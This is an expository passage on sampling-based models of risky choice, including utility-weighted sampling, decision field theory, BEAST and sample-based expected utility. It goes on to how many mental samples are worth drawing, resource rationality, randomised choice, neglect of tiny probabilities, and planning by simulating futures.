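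### Replacing the unknown expected utility

This recipe is circular, because to draw from the variance-minimising q, the agent has to know the expected utility it is trying to estimate.

Lieder and colleagues answer that a rough substitute will do. The agent can measure extremity from a reference point ū, such as the average utility of its past decisions in similar situations, a quantity that reward learning in the midbrain appears to track anyway. For an agent without relevant experience, Lieder and colleagues argued in the original version of the model that zero is the most principled guess, because the expected gain is as likely to be positive as negative. The resulting rule is utility-weighted sampling:

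q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|.

The weight p/q is now proportional to 1/|u − ū|, so the agent can calculate it from the utility of the simulated outcome alone, without knowing any probability. If ū is zero, multiplying a utility by its weight leaves only its sign. The estimate then becomes

estimate = (number of gains − number of losses) / Σ 1/|u(oᵢ)|.

To choose, the agent only has to simulate a few outcomes and count whether gains or losses came up more often. When choosing between two uncertain options, it simulates pairs of outcomes, favouring pairs with very different utilities, and counts how often each option does better. In an example from Lieder and colleagues, the agent chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. Each simulated outcome has an 84% chance of being a win, and with two samples the agent takes the gamble 84% of the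 time if it settles ties at random. It would do equally well with one sample, since the second can only confirm the first or produce a tie.

The agent can count a gain of 199 and a loss of 1 equally because its sampling already accounts for their sizes. The chance that a sample is a gain equals the probability-weighted sum of all gains divided by the same sum for gains and losses together, ignoring signs. This chance exceeds one half exactly when the expected utility is positive, whatever the number of outcomes, so with enough samples the count favours the right choice. For the ticket, the sums are 0.01 × 199 = 1.99 for gains and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for losses. The agent therefore simulates a win 67% of the time, and with ten samples and random tie-breaking it buys the ticket 86% of the time.

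With a prize of 50 instead of 200, the ticket is a bad bet, and the utility-weighted agent buys it only 14% of the time. An agent with ten representative samples buys each ticket 9.6% of the time, because its choice depends only on whether it has simulated a win. It makes slightly fewer mistakes than the utility-weighted agent when the prize is smaller, but only because it turns down nearly every lottery.

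In Russian roulette, utility-weighted sampling with ū = 0 simulates death in the first sample more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough. The supposedly optimal distribution, which uses the true expected utility, would simulate death only half the time and need 14 samples for the same reliability, because it minimises the error of the estimate rather than the chance of a wrong choice. The single utility-weighted sample yields an estimate of minus one billion, about six times too low, but the agent should refuse to play at either value. For the one-in-a-million disaster, Lieder and colleagues calculate that the first sample is the disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

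### How memory could do the weighting

The agent needs a way to draw from q without calculating p × |u − ū| for every possible outcome, since sampling is meant to avoid going through them all. Lieder and colleagues propose that the agent acquires this ability as a by-product of learning. Each time it experiences an outcome, the link in memory between the action and that outcome strengthens in proportion to |u − ū|, the size of the surprise. When the agent later considers the action, it recalls outcomes in proportion to the strength of their links. A link strengthens more often if its outcome is frequent and by a larger amount if its outcome is extreme, so recall comes to follow p × |u − ū| without the agent ever calculating that product.

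A hypothetical gambler has lost $1 in each of 1,345 rounds and won $1,000 in one other round. If utility equals dollars and the reference point is zero, the losses have a combined strength of 1,345 and the win has a strength of 1,000. The win comes to mind first 43% of the time, although it happened in fewer than one in a thousand rounds.

An agent that simulates outcomes by recalling past ones cannot simulate an outcome it has never experienced. For example, someone who has bought 100 tickets, each with a 1% chance of winning, has a 37% chance of having no win to recall. Forgetting has a similar effect. Lieder and colleagues use both effects to explain why people often give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them in a description.

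The reference point can also cause errors, because an outcome whose utility is exactly ū is never simulated, and no weight can correct for an outcome that is missing from the samples. A regular buyer of tickets whose reference point has settled at −1 would imagine only wins and would buy even the ticket with a prize of 50. Likewise, an agent with a reference point of zero would value a 1% chance of $100 at the full $100, because it would never simulate winning nothing. In the model of Lieder and colleagues, random noise in the utilities keeps them from exactly equalling the reference point. The problem doesn't affect a direct comparison of two options when ū = 0, since the agent then skips only the cases in which both are equally good.

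### From neglect to overweighting

Under utility-weighted sampling, the ratio of simulated to true frequency is

q(o) / p(o) = |u(o) − ū| / (average of |u − ū| over all outcomes).

The agent simulates outcomes that are more extreme than average more often than their probabilities warrant, whether they are rare or common. In many lotteries and disasters, the extreme outcome is also rare, so the agent simulates too often an outcome that it would neglect under representative sampling.

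The weights are supposed to undo this distortion, but with few samples they only partly succeed. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that the ticket wins from the weighted share of wins among its samples. The true chance is 1%. Its estimates average 67% with one sample, 45% with two and 3.1% with ten. For larger n, Lieder and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the proportion by which the agent overestimates an outcome's frequency:

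relative overestimate ≈ (1/n) × (c − 1/|u(o) − ū|),

up to a scale factor, where c is a constant. The overestimate grows with the extremity of the outcome, levels off for very extreme ones and shrinks as the agent takes more samples. An agent that samples well for the purpose of choosing can therefore hold badly distorted beliefs about how often things happen. Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions*, note that when stakes are high and probabilities low, no correction can make both kinds of judgement unbiased from a few samples.

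If utility equals dollars, a 1% chance of $100 is exactly as good as a sure $1. An agent with two representative samples takes the gamble only 2% of the time. A utility-weighted agent that compares the options directly simulates winning and losing equally often, so it takes the gamble 50% of the time with any number of samples. In this example, utility weighting corrects the neglect of the rare win without making the agent prefer long shots.

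In Lieder and colleagues' account, that preference comes from noise. They divide all amounts by the range of possible payoffs, so that winning is better than the sure dollar by 0.99 and losing is worse by 0.01, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.17. The noise makes losing look better than the sure dollar about 48% of the time but almost never makes winning look worse, so the count shifts towards the gamble. With a 99% chance of $100 against a sure $99, losing is the extreme outcome, and the same noise shifts the count towards the sure amount. When the amounts are losses, both tendencies reverse. This produces the fourfold pattern of risk preferences, in which people tend to seek risk for improbable gains and probable losses, and to avoid it for probable gains and improbable losses. Since every further sample adds to the shift, the model implies that people who think longer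 about such evenly matched choices become less consistent.

### Rival sampling rules

Other models of choice also rely on mental sampling, but they differ on what the agent samples. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (Spicer, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones side by side and then tests them.

**Decision field theory** describes attention shifting between possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. This is representative sampling with a different stopping rule. The agent adds up the sampled differences in value until the total reaches a threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 10, an agent offered the ticket declines after ten losing samples in a row and buys as soon as it simulates a win. It buys 9.6% of the time, exactly as often as an agent that always draws ten samples.

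A variant called DFTe mixes the true probabilities with a uniform distribution over the outcomes, to represent moments of distraction when the agent is equally likely to attend to any outcome. If the agent is distracted 10% of the time, it simulates a win on the ticket with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. With ten samples, or the threshold of 10, it buys the ticket 46% of the time. The agent doesn't reweight its samples, so drawing more of them doesn't remove the distortion. Its long-run estimate for the ticket is +10.8, and with enough samples it would also favour the ticket with a prize of 50, which it would value at +1.95.

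When distracted, the agent samples uniformly from the listed outcomes, so its estimates depend on how many outcomes a description lists. Spicer and colleagues compare a gamble with a 60% chance of £1 and a 40% chance of £50 to a version that splits the large prize into £44, £48 and £50, with chances of 10%, 10% and 20%. The split version has a lower expected value, £19.80 against £20.60. But with 10% distraction, the agent's long-run estimate is higher for the split version, £21.40 against £21.09, because three of its four outcomes are large prizes. Splitting an outcome into parts of equal utility does not affect utility-weighted sampling.

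In a 2014 paper, Sudeep Bhatia proposed adding error to the way decision field theory samples events. According to the abstract, which Suzanne (2014) posted on a University of Nottingham blog, this lets the theory predict four well-known violations of expected utility theory that it could not predict before, including the effect of splitting events. Kellen and colleagues (2020) treat the extended theory, DFTe, as a serious rival to cumulative prospect theory, the leading descriptive model of risky choice, in which people distort probabilities and value gains and losses differently.

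**BEAST** ("Best Estimate and Sampling Tools") assumes that the agent switches at random between several ways of sampling. The agent may draw from the true probabilities, draw from a uniform distribution, consider only the worst outcome of each option, or consider only whether outcomes are gains or losses, ignoring their size. Uniform draws strongly favour buying the ticket, because they average 99. Considering only the worst outcome counts against buying, because that outcome is always a loss of 1. Ignoring size also counts against buying, because 99% of the ticket's outcomes are losses. The prediction therefore depends on how often the agent uses each tool. BEAST also adds the true expected value of each option to the sampled values, so its agent already has the number that a sampling agent is trying to estimate.

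In **decision by sampling**, the sample consists of events the agent recalls from memory rather than simulated outcomes. An outcome's value is the share of those events that it beats. Suppose that losing 1 beats 40% of the recalled events, breaking even beats 50% and winning 199 beats all of them. If the agent weights these values by probability, the ticket scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.406 and declining scores 0.5, so the agent declines. A larger prize would not change the choice, because winning already has the highest possible value. With different memories, the agent could choose to buy the same ticket.

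**Sample-based expected utility** is the closest relative of utility-weighted sampling. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that minimising the variance makes sense only when n is large, although the theory is about agents that draw few samples. They include the bias in the quantity to be minimised and arrive at a distribution that depends on n. Writing d for the distance |u − EU|, their formula simplifies to

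q(o) ∝ p(o) × √(d² + d/√n).

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the distribution approaches the variance-minimising one. When n is small, it gives ordinary outcomes more probability. In their simulations, Nobandegani and colleagues use zero in place of the unknown expected utility. An agent that does this imagines the ticket winning 59% of the time when n = 1 and 64% when n = 10, compared with 67% under utility-weighted sampling.

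The weights also change, so a small gain or loss no longer counts as a full vote. This produces the fourfold pattern without noise. Offered a 1% chance of $100 or a sure $1, an agent that draws two samples takes the gamble whenever it simulates at least one win, which happens 68% of the time. Offered a 99% chance of $100 or a sure $99, it takes the gamble 32% of the time. An agent that draws only one sample can't get mixed results, and it takes the first gamble only 42% of the time. *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Violation of Cumulative Independence* (Cao, Nobandegani and Shultz, 2022) applies the model to a simulated population in which equal numbers of people draw each number of samples from one to six.

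However, the formula's predictions depend on the unit of utility. An agent with one sample imagines winning the ticket 59% of the time, but this falls to 20% if all utilities are divided by 100 and rises to 67% if they are multiplied by 100. Multiplying utilities by a constant multiplies both squared bias and variance by the square of that constant, so a distribution that truly minimised their sum would be the same in any unit. Anyone who fits the model has to treat the unit as an additional assumption.

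The table below compares the rules that estimate expected utility by simulating an option's own outcomes. Each agent draws exactly ten samples and breaks ties at random.

| Sampling rule | Ticket (worth +1) | Ticket with a prize of 50 (−0.5) | Mirror bet (−1) | Coin bet: gain 21 or lose 19 (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling | 9.6% | 9.6% | 90.4% | 62% |
| Mixture with 10% uniform | 46% | 46% | 54% | 62% |
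| Variance-minimising q | 83% | 17% | 17% | 62% |
| Utility-weighted sampling, ū = 0 | 86% | 14% | 14% | 56% |
| Sample-based expected utility, EU set to 0 | 89% | 15% | 11% | 68% |

An agent treats the two tickets alike under representative sampling and the uniform mixture, but very differently under the other three rules. When choosing between the two favourable bets, an agent with ten representative samples prefers coin tosses to lotteries. Under the other three rules, which concentrate on extreme outcomes, it prefers lotteries.

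## How many samples to take, and whether taking few is rational

More simulations bring an agent's estimates closer to exact, but when time is limited, each one takes time the agent could spend acting. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (*One and Done?*, 2014) calculated how many samples earn the most reward per unit of time and concluded that the best number is often one. They were replying to psychologists who argued that people cannot be Bayesian reasoners if they seem to rely on about two samples.

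### Reward per unit of time

In one example, a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver simulates the city's traffic n times, notes which route is faster each time, and takes the route that is faster most often. Each simulation covers both routes, so the driver compares them under the same traffic conditions. The faster route earns a payoff of 1 and the slower one earns 0.

Suppose the bridge is faster with probability p = 0.7, and let q be the probability that most of the samples favour it. Then

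expected reward = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples raise *q* to 0.784 and the expected reward to 0.61. Even unlimited samples raise the expected reward only to 0.70, because the tunnel is faster 30% of the time. If acting on a decision takes as long as drawing *a* samples, a decision based on *n* samples takes *n* + *a* times as long as drawing one sample. The reward rate is the expected reward divided by *n* + *a*.

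| Samples (n) | Chance of choosing the bridge | Expected reward | Reward per 1,000 units of time, a = 10 | Reward per 1,000 units of time, a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0.50 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.58 | **52.7** | 5.74 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.61 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.63 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 87% | 0.65 | 38.2 | **6.07** |
| 9 | 90% | 0.66 | 34.8 | 6.06 |

One sample is best when acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, and seven are best when acting takes as long as drawing 100. The table leaves out even numbers of samples because they never do better than the odd number just below them.

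A real agent doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues average over all values from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. A perfectly informed agent would then earn 0.75 on average. For an odd number of samples, the formula above implies an average shortfall of

shortfall = 1 / (4 × (n + 2)).

An agent that takes one sample earns 0.67 on average, which gives it two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. With three samples it earns 0.70. For large a, the best number of samples is roughly √(a/3), so an agent that learns to simulate a hundred times faster should take only about ten times as many.

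Penalties for mistakes make sampling more worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the best number of samples for large a is closer to √a, and Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best when a is below 10. If mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should guess when a is below 3 and draw one sample when it is between 3 and 39. (Vul and colleagues put the first threshold at 2, but their formula gives 3.) They speculate that a value of a near 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds.

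More alternatives call for more samples. With 32 alternatives, the best number of samples reaches 75 when sampling takes the least time, although one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times. Vul and colleagues also find that the best number grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, while accuracy falls. This matches the Hick–Hyman law, which describes how response times grow with the number of options. For continuous choices, such as where to aim a throw, extra samples are worth taking only when the task is moderately difficult. Careful aim won't help someone throw a paper ball from the Empire State Building into a bin on the street, and it isn't needed when the bin is directly under the thrower's hand.

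These results assume that samples are exact, independent draws from the agent's beliefs, that drawing them uses up only time, and that the agent draws fresh ones for every decision. Vul and colleagues argue that relaxing some of these assumptions would strengthen their case for taking few samples, because sampling may also take effort and an agent with an inaccurate model of the world gains less from sampling. Reusing samples weakens that case, because the time and effort spent drawing each one then serve several decisions.

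### Probability matching

The bridge is faster 70% of the time, so a driver who takes one sample chooses it 70% of the time. This is called probability matching, and it earns an average of 0.58 per decision, while always taking the bridge would earn 0.70. Psychologists have studied it mostly in repeated prediction tasks, in which people learn how often each of two options is rewarded and then tend to choose each about that often.

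Vul and colleagues measure how far people depart from matching with the exponent L in

P(choose A) / P(choose B) = (p / (1 − p))^L.

An exponent L of 1 corresponds to matching, and an infinite L corresponds to choosing the better option every time. This exponent was converted into an estimated number of samples for 25 published studies. On logarithmic scales, the estimate correlated with the stakes, meaning the money people could gain by maximising instead of matching (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The association is probably real, but the studies also differed in other ways. The exponent also measures only consistency, so anything that made people more consistent would look like extra samples.

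Saving time also does little to justify matching in these experiments. Once a person has learned that one option pays 70% of the time, they can choose it on every trial without further simulation. The argument for taking a single sample is stronger when each decision is new, as it is for a driver in an unfamiliar city.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes effort. If the first four of seven samples favour the bridge, the remaining three cannot change the choice. An agent that stops as soon as four samples favour the same route makes the same choices as one that always draws seven, but with p = 0.7 it needs only 5.4 samples on average. Vul and colleagues call this stopping rule the accumulator policy.

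A better rule is to stop when one option leads the other by a set number of votes, T. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which reaches a given level of confidence with the fewest samples on average. The chance of choosing the better option is

q = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T),

and the average number of samples is T × (2q − 1) / (2p − 1). With p = 0.7 and a lead of three, the driver chooses the bridge 93% of the time after an average of 6.4 samples. A fixed count would need eleven samples for nearly the same accuracy. When acting takes as long as 100 samples, the lead of three earns 3.8% more per unit of time than the best fixed count. At a ratio of 10 the best lead is one, which means stopping after the first sample. Across the costs they tested, Vul and colleagues find that the best versions of all three policies use similar numbers of samples, so their case for drawing few doesn't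 depend on the stopping rule.

The formula for q also reproduces the exponent L exactly, with L = T. So a person who chooses more consistently than probability matching predicts might be waiting for a lead of two or three.

The policies differ more in their predictions about response times. An agent with a fixed count thinks equally long about easy and hard choices, unless the simulations themselves take longer. An agent that waits for a lead of three needs 3.7 samples on average when p is 0.9, 6.4 when it is 0.7 and 9 when it is 0.5. At the same p, its slow decisions are as accurate as its fast ones, because it always stops with the same lead. Under the accumulator policy with four votes, slow decisions are less accurate. At p = 0.7, the driver chooses the bridge 97% of the time when sampling stops after four samples, but only 70% of the time when it stops after seven.

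If the samples are very small and numerous, the lead becomes a continuous path that drifts towards the better option while noise pushes it back and forth. This is the drift diffusion model, which psychologists commonly use to explain response times. The agent chooses when the path reaches a boundary at a distance B in either direction. With drift v and noise s,

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB/s²)), and average time = (B/v) × tanh(vB/s²).

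If the drift is proportional to the gap in expected utility and the noise is the same for every pair of options, the diffusion model's choice probabilities are exactly softmax. An analyst who finds that softmax fits a set of choices can therefore learn more from response times, which softmax does not predict. The diffusion model predicts longer response times when the options' expected utilities are close.

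### Higher stakes

Vul and colleagues predict that people will draw more samples when the stakes are higher. Their reward-rate formula alone doesn't imply this, because multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every reward rate by ten and leaves the best sample count unchanged. The prediction requires that sampling use up something whose value doesn't rise with the payoffs, such as effort or time that the agent could spend on other, less important decisions.

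Suppose each sample costs 1 unit of utility and the bridge is again faster with probability 0.7. The driver should take five samples if choosing the faster route is worth 100 units, and 21 if it is worth 1,000. An agent that waits for a lead would instead raise its threshold as the stakes rise, which adds most of the extra samples to close choices. Doubling the required lead from three to six doubles the average number of samples, from 3.7 to 7.5, when the bridge is faster with probability 0.9, but quadruples it, from 9 to 36, when that probability is 0.5.

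### Where the argument fails

The driver's problem has only two payoffs, so the option that is better more often is also better on average. Buying the ticket is better on average but worse 99% of the time. For bets this skewed, deciding from a few representative samples is worse than tossing a coin. An agent with ten samples gains 0.096 per offer of the ticket, while one that tosses a coin buys half the time and gains 0.5. An agent needs at least 69 samples to do better than the coin-tosser. With the mirror bet, the coin-tosser loses 0.5 per offer and the ten-sample agent loses 0.904.

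Bounded stakes limit the damage from overlooking an event. Suppose an event has probability p and changes the comparison between two options by at most M. An agent with n samples misses it with probability (1 − p)^n, and missing it costs at most p × M. The average loss from the oversight is therefore at most

p × M × (1 − p)^n.

With ten samples, this loss never exceeds 3.5% of M, whatever p is. When M is the loss from a detour, 3.5% of it may be too small to justify more thought. When M is a billion, as in Russian roulette, the same bound allows a loss of 35 million. Vul and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call it the Black Swan problem, after Taleb's term for rare events with extreme consequences.

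A stopping rule can make the problem worse. If an agent counts only which option does better in each sample and stops once one option leads by three, it plays Russian roulette 99.2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes it even more likely to play. If it adds up the sampled utilities and stops at a total of 3, it plays 58% of the time, as often as an agent that always draws three samples. Under either rule, the agent can treat a run of harmless samples as enough evidence to play.

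Taking more samples when the stakes are high is not enough either. If each sample lowers the agent's utility by as much as the thrill of one round raises it, the agent should draw about 95 samples before deciding whether to play. But it can work this out only if it already knows that death is a possible outcome and how bad it would be. An agent that learns the stakes from its samples has no reason to continue after a few harmless ones. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes situations more often than their probabilities warrant. Lieder and colleagues later developed this idea into utility-weighted sampling.

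### Judging a procedure net of its costs

Whether an agent is rational to take few samples depends on the standard. One standard is whether the choice maximizes expected utility, and an agent that takes ten samples of the ticket usually fails it. Another is whether the agent's way of deciding is a good one, given the time and computation it takes. Lieder (2020) bases the theory of resource rationality on this second standard.

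Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the standard as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π).

Here π is a procedure for deciding, U(π) is how well its choices turn out in a given environment, and C(π) is the penalty for the resources it uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend a version of the same idea as a method for explaining human thought. The reward-rate calculation is a special case. When acting takes as long as 100 samples, the highest achievable reward rate is about 0.0061 per unit of time, which is the reward the driver gives up by drawing one more sample. Subtracting that amount for every sample and maximising the net reward again gives seven samples.

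The best procedure depends on how time is limited as well as how much there is. Icard illustrates this with a mail-sorting machine that Russell and Subramanian analysed. The machine uses neural networks to read handwritten postcodes, and it jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished. The more accurate networks may be slower. If the deadline is fixed, the machine should run the best network that can finish in time. If the next letter could arrive at any moment, it can do better by running several faster networks in order of quality, so that it already has a reasonable answer if time runs out.

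U(π) measures how well choices actually turn out, so it counts every outcome, including disasters that the agent never simulates. By this standard, drawing few samples is justified only where the resulting mistakes lose little utility.

### Objections to the standard

The most obvious worry is that an analyst can justify any behaviour by assuming a suitable ratio between the time it takes to act and the time it takes to draw a sample. In the driver's problem, one sample is optimal when acting takes as long as 7 to 33 samples, three when it takes as long as 34 to 54, five from 55 to 80 and seven from 81 to 112. Every odd number is optimal at some ratio. The fact that someone draws five samples therefore doesn't show that five is rational for them, unless the analyst has separately measured how long a sample takes.

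Defenders can answer that the theory is testable when one cost has to explain several observations. An analyst could estimate the time per sample from choices between two options, then predict how response time and accuracy change with eight options. Icard also describes an approach that avoids detailed costs. The analyst lists the procedures that the agent could feasibly run, treats their costs as equal and compares only their results. The analyst can then no longer adjust the costs, but the conclusion depends on which procedures are on the list.

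A second objection is that an agent that must first calculate the best sample count faces a new decision problem, which may be as hard as the original one and raises the same question of how long to think. Icard replies that V(π) is an outside assessment. The agent doesn't have to calculate it or even try to maximise it, and the best procedure may be to act without deliberating at all. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) takes a similar view of inference in general, judging a mental process by how much it helps the agent achieve its ends.

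The driver's problem suggests that someone who always takes the same small number of samples often has little to gain from calculating the ideal number. When acting takes as long as 100 samples, a driver who always takes one sample earns 95% of the best possible rate, and one who takes five or nine earns more than 99%. When acting takes as long as 1,000 samples, 25 samples are best, but a driver who takes one still earns 86% of the best possible rate.

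Icard's reply to the regress defends resource rationality less well as a description of people than as a standard for judging them. According to work he cites, finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as difficult as solving the original problem, and evolution would face the same obstacle as an individual. If so, people may never reach the optimum, even though it remains a coherent standard. An analyst who assumes that people have reached it therefore needs evidence.

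Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that resource-rational modeling covers too few ways of thinking. These models often start with an ideal calculation and approximate it with less computation, usually by sampling. But drawing one exact, independent sample can require as much work as the ideal calculation. In his example, an observer watches a shopper walk through a mall and wants to predict the next step from the shopper's likely goals. One way to draw a sample is to simulate whole trips until one matches every step seen so far. If those steps had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the observer needs a million simulated trips on average to get one sample. If the shopper has five goals with ten possible values each, an exact calculation covers only 100,000 combinations.

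The observer could also avoid both methods by memorising the routes that shoppers usually take. Prediction would then take almost no computation, but the routes would take up memory and be useless in a different mall. A model of shoppers' goals takes more computation for each prediction but also works in new places. Davis therefore wants to optimise an agent's representation of a problem together with its procedure for solving it, and to judge both over all the tasks the agent is likely to face.

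Vul and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect one exact sample to require a lot of calculation, and the more calculation each sample requires, the stronger the case for taking fewer. That addresses how many samples to take, but not why the agent should sample at all. For the ticket, multiplying two utilities by two probabilities and adding the results is quicker than imagining ten draws. If an agent knows the odds and can do the sum, sampling instead is not resource-rational. Sampling is easier to defend when the agent can imagine outcomes but has no list of them and no numbers to multiply.

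Davis's objection is about which alternatives the analyst should compare before calling a sampling agent optimal. He uses the same kind of standard as Icard, scoring each combination of procedure and representation by its reward minus its cost.

### Whether it can be rational to choose at random

Sampling makes choices random, and randomness can't improve a choice. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, a driver who takes the bridge with probability q has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1.

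In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) accepts this argument but identifies two situations in which randomising is still reasonable. One is when the agent has no time left to think and the best option it has found involves chance. For example, a footballer taking a penalty may not be able to predict which way the goalkeeper will dive, but picking a side at random guarantees an even chance of shooting the other way.

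The other situation is limited memory, where randomness helps even if thinking takes no time or effort. Icard considers a driver who will meet 35 stop signs. Running one carries a 10% chance of a fine of 20, and stopping K times costs a total of 1.1^K because wear on the car accumulates. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and run three, at an expected cost of 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier stops can't follow it. For that driver, running each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4, compared with 28.1 for always stopping.

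Memory also limits learning. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. An agent with only two mental states has to guess which. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess 99% until it sees a tail and 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly more often than chance after 500, because by then it has almost certainly seen a tail in either case. If it instead switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads, it is right about 77% of the time however long the sequence becomes.

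Neither of Icard's reasons makes a sampling agent's randomness valuable in itself. With one sample, the driver takes the tunnel 30% of the time because the estimate is poor. The driver would do better with an equally quick method that always picked the bridge. The argument for accepting these random errors is that they do less harm than the effort of avoiding them would.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

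An agent that takes few samples ignores most improbable outcomes, and some philosophers have defended ignoring them on principle. In the eighteenth century, Buffon proposed treating any probability below about one in 10,000 as zero. Modern defenders of such thresholds usually want to avoid fanaticism, the conclusion that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any ordinary certain good. Expected-utility maximisation leads to that conclusion if utilities have no upper limit.

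This defence doesn't fit a sampling agent very well. An agent with ten samples misses a 5% chance 60% of the time, and few people would call a 5% chance of death negligible. An agent would need about 7,000 samples to have an even chance of noticing an event with Buffon's probability of one in 10,000. A sampling agent can also value identical bets differently, which someone who follows a threshold would not do. When the agent happens to simulate an improbable outcome, it gives that outcome far too much weight, as when a single simulated win raises its estimate of the ticket to +19.

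Sampling avoids a well-known problem with thresholds, which is that the agent's decision can depend on how it describes the prize. Suppose the ticket's 1% chance of winning consists of 1,000 separate winning numbers, each with a probability of one in 100,000. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 would ignore every winning number if it considered them separately, but would not ignore the combined chance of winning. With sampling, the chance of simulating a win depends only on the total probability.

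Both approaches have trouble with repeated risks. Suppose someone rides without a helmet every day for 10,000 days, with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each day. Their chance of having an accident at some point is about 1%. A threshold applied to each day separately allows every ride, though a threshold applied to the whole series may not. A sampling agent that considers one day at a time will almost never simulate an accident. Even if it treats all 10,000 days as a single choice, ten samples have only about a 10% chance of including one.

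The resource-rational defence is narrower and doesn't depend on a probability threshold. Missing an outcome with probability p lowers expected utility by at most p × M, where M is the most utility at stake in that outcome. If a one-in-a-million event could reduce the agent's utility by 1,000 units, ignoring it loses at most 0.001 units per choice on average, which is unlikely to justify the long search needed to find it. If the event could reduce utility by a billion units, ignoring it loses about 1,000 units per choice on average, so the search may be worthwhile even though the probability is the same.

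One could reject this reasoning by denying that expected utility is the right measure of how well things turn out. Icard's framework allows this, since U(π) can combine outcomes in another way, such as one based on regret. A philosopher who thinks expected utility gives too much weight to very improbable outcomes could therefore approve of the sampling agent ignoring some of them. But the philosopher would need a reason to ignore those outcomes that doesn't depend on the agent's failure to simulate them.

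Many agents have an alternative to either ignoring a disaster or simulating it hundreds of thousands of times. A motorcyclist, for example, can follow a rule about wearing a helmet, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require imagining a crash before each ride. When such a rule is available, ignoring the danger because it didn't come to mind is a limitation of the agent's procedure that the effort of thinking doesn't justify.

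## Plans with several steps

Many choices only begin a plan, and their value depends on what the agent does next. A sampling agent can evaluate such choices by simulating whole futures instead of single outcomes:

1. For each action it could take now, simulate n futures that start with that action and run to the end of the plan.
2. Add up the utilities along each future and average the n totals.
3. Take the action with the highest average, see what happens, and repeat the procedure from the new situation.

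To simulate beyond its first action, an agent needs a rule for choosing the later ones. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) used existing backgammon programs as this rule, ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon, an extremely strong neural network. They report that choosing moves by simulation substantially reduced every program's error rate, in some cases by a factor of five or more. Even a poor rule for later choices can therefore produce useful simulations.

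### A hundred days of tickets

Suppose a shop sells a new ticket every day for 100 days. An agent that draws ten samples each day buys 9.6% of the time and gains about 9.6 in total. Now suppose a second agent simulates ten futures of 100 days each, then decides once whether to buy every day or never. It prefers buying if the ten futures contain at least six wins in total, and they contain ten on average. It therefore chooses to buy every day with a probability of about 93%, for an expected gain of about 93. Both agents simulate 1,000 tickets, but the second uses all of them for a single decision.

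An agent that reconsiders every day loses this advantage. On the first day, it compares buying a ticket with declining, and each simulated future includes the other 99 days. If it assumes that it will decline all later tickets, it buys today's 9.6% of the time, as before. If it assumes that it will buy them all, and simulates separate futures for the two actions, chance differences in the later tickets' outcomes outweigh the effect of today's ticket, and it buys about 46% of the time. If it likewise assumes that it will accept every later mirror bet, it accepts today's about 54% of the time, although it should refuse.

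Today's ticket is worth the same whatever the agent does later, so the agent's assumption about its later choices affects only the noise in its estimates. If the agent uses the same simulated later outcomes for both actions, that noise cancels and the rate returns to 9.6%.

### What the agent assumes about its later choices

Often the assumption changes the value of the first action too. Evans and colleagues define expected utility in a sequence recursively:

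EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′).

Here s is the present situation, a is the action taken now, s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The average covers everything the agent is uncertain about, including its own later choice.

Suppose the agent can visit either a shop that will offer it one ticket or one that will offer it one mirror bet. The value of each visit depends on what the agent expects to choose there.

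| Assumed choice at the shop | Value of visiting the ticket shop | Value of visiting the mirror-bet shop |
|---|---|---|
| The better option | +1 | 0 |
| Either option, with equal probability | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Whichever option ten samples favour | +0.096 | −0.904 |

An agent that assumes its later choices will be perfect would pay 0.5 to reach the ticket shop. If it then draws ten samples, it leaves without a ticket nine times out of ten and loses about 0.4 per trip on average. An agent that predicts its own errors would stay at home. It would also pay up to 0.9 to avoid the mirror-bet shop, because it expects to accept a bad bet there. It could learn this from the results of past visits, without working out the odds.

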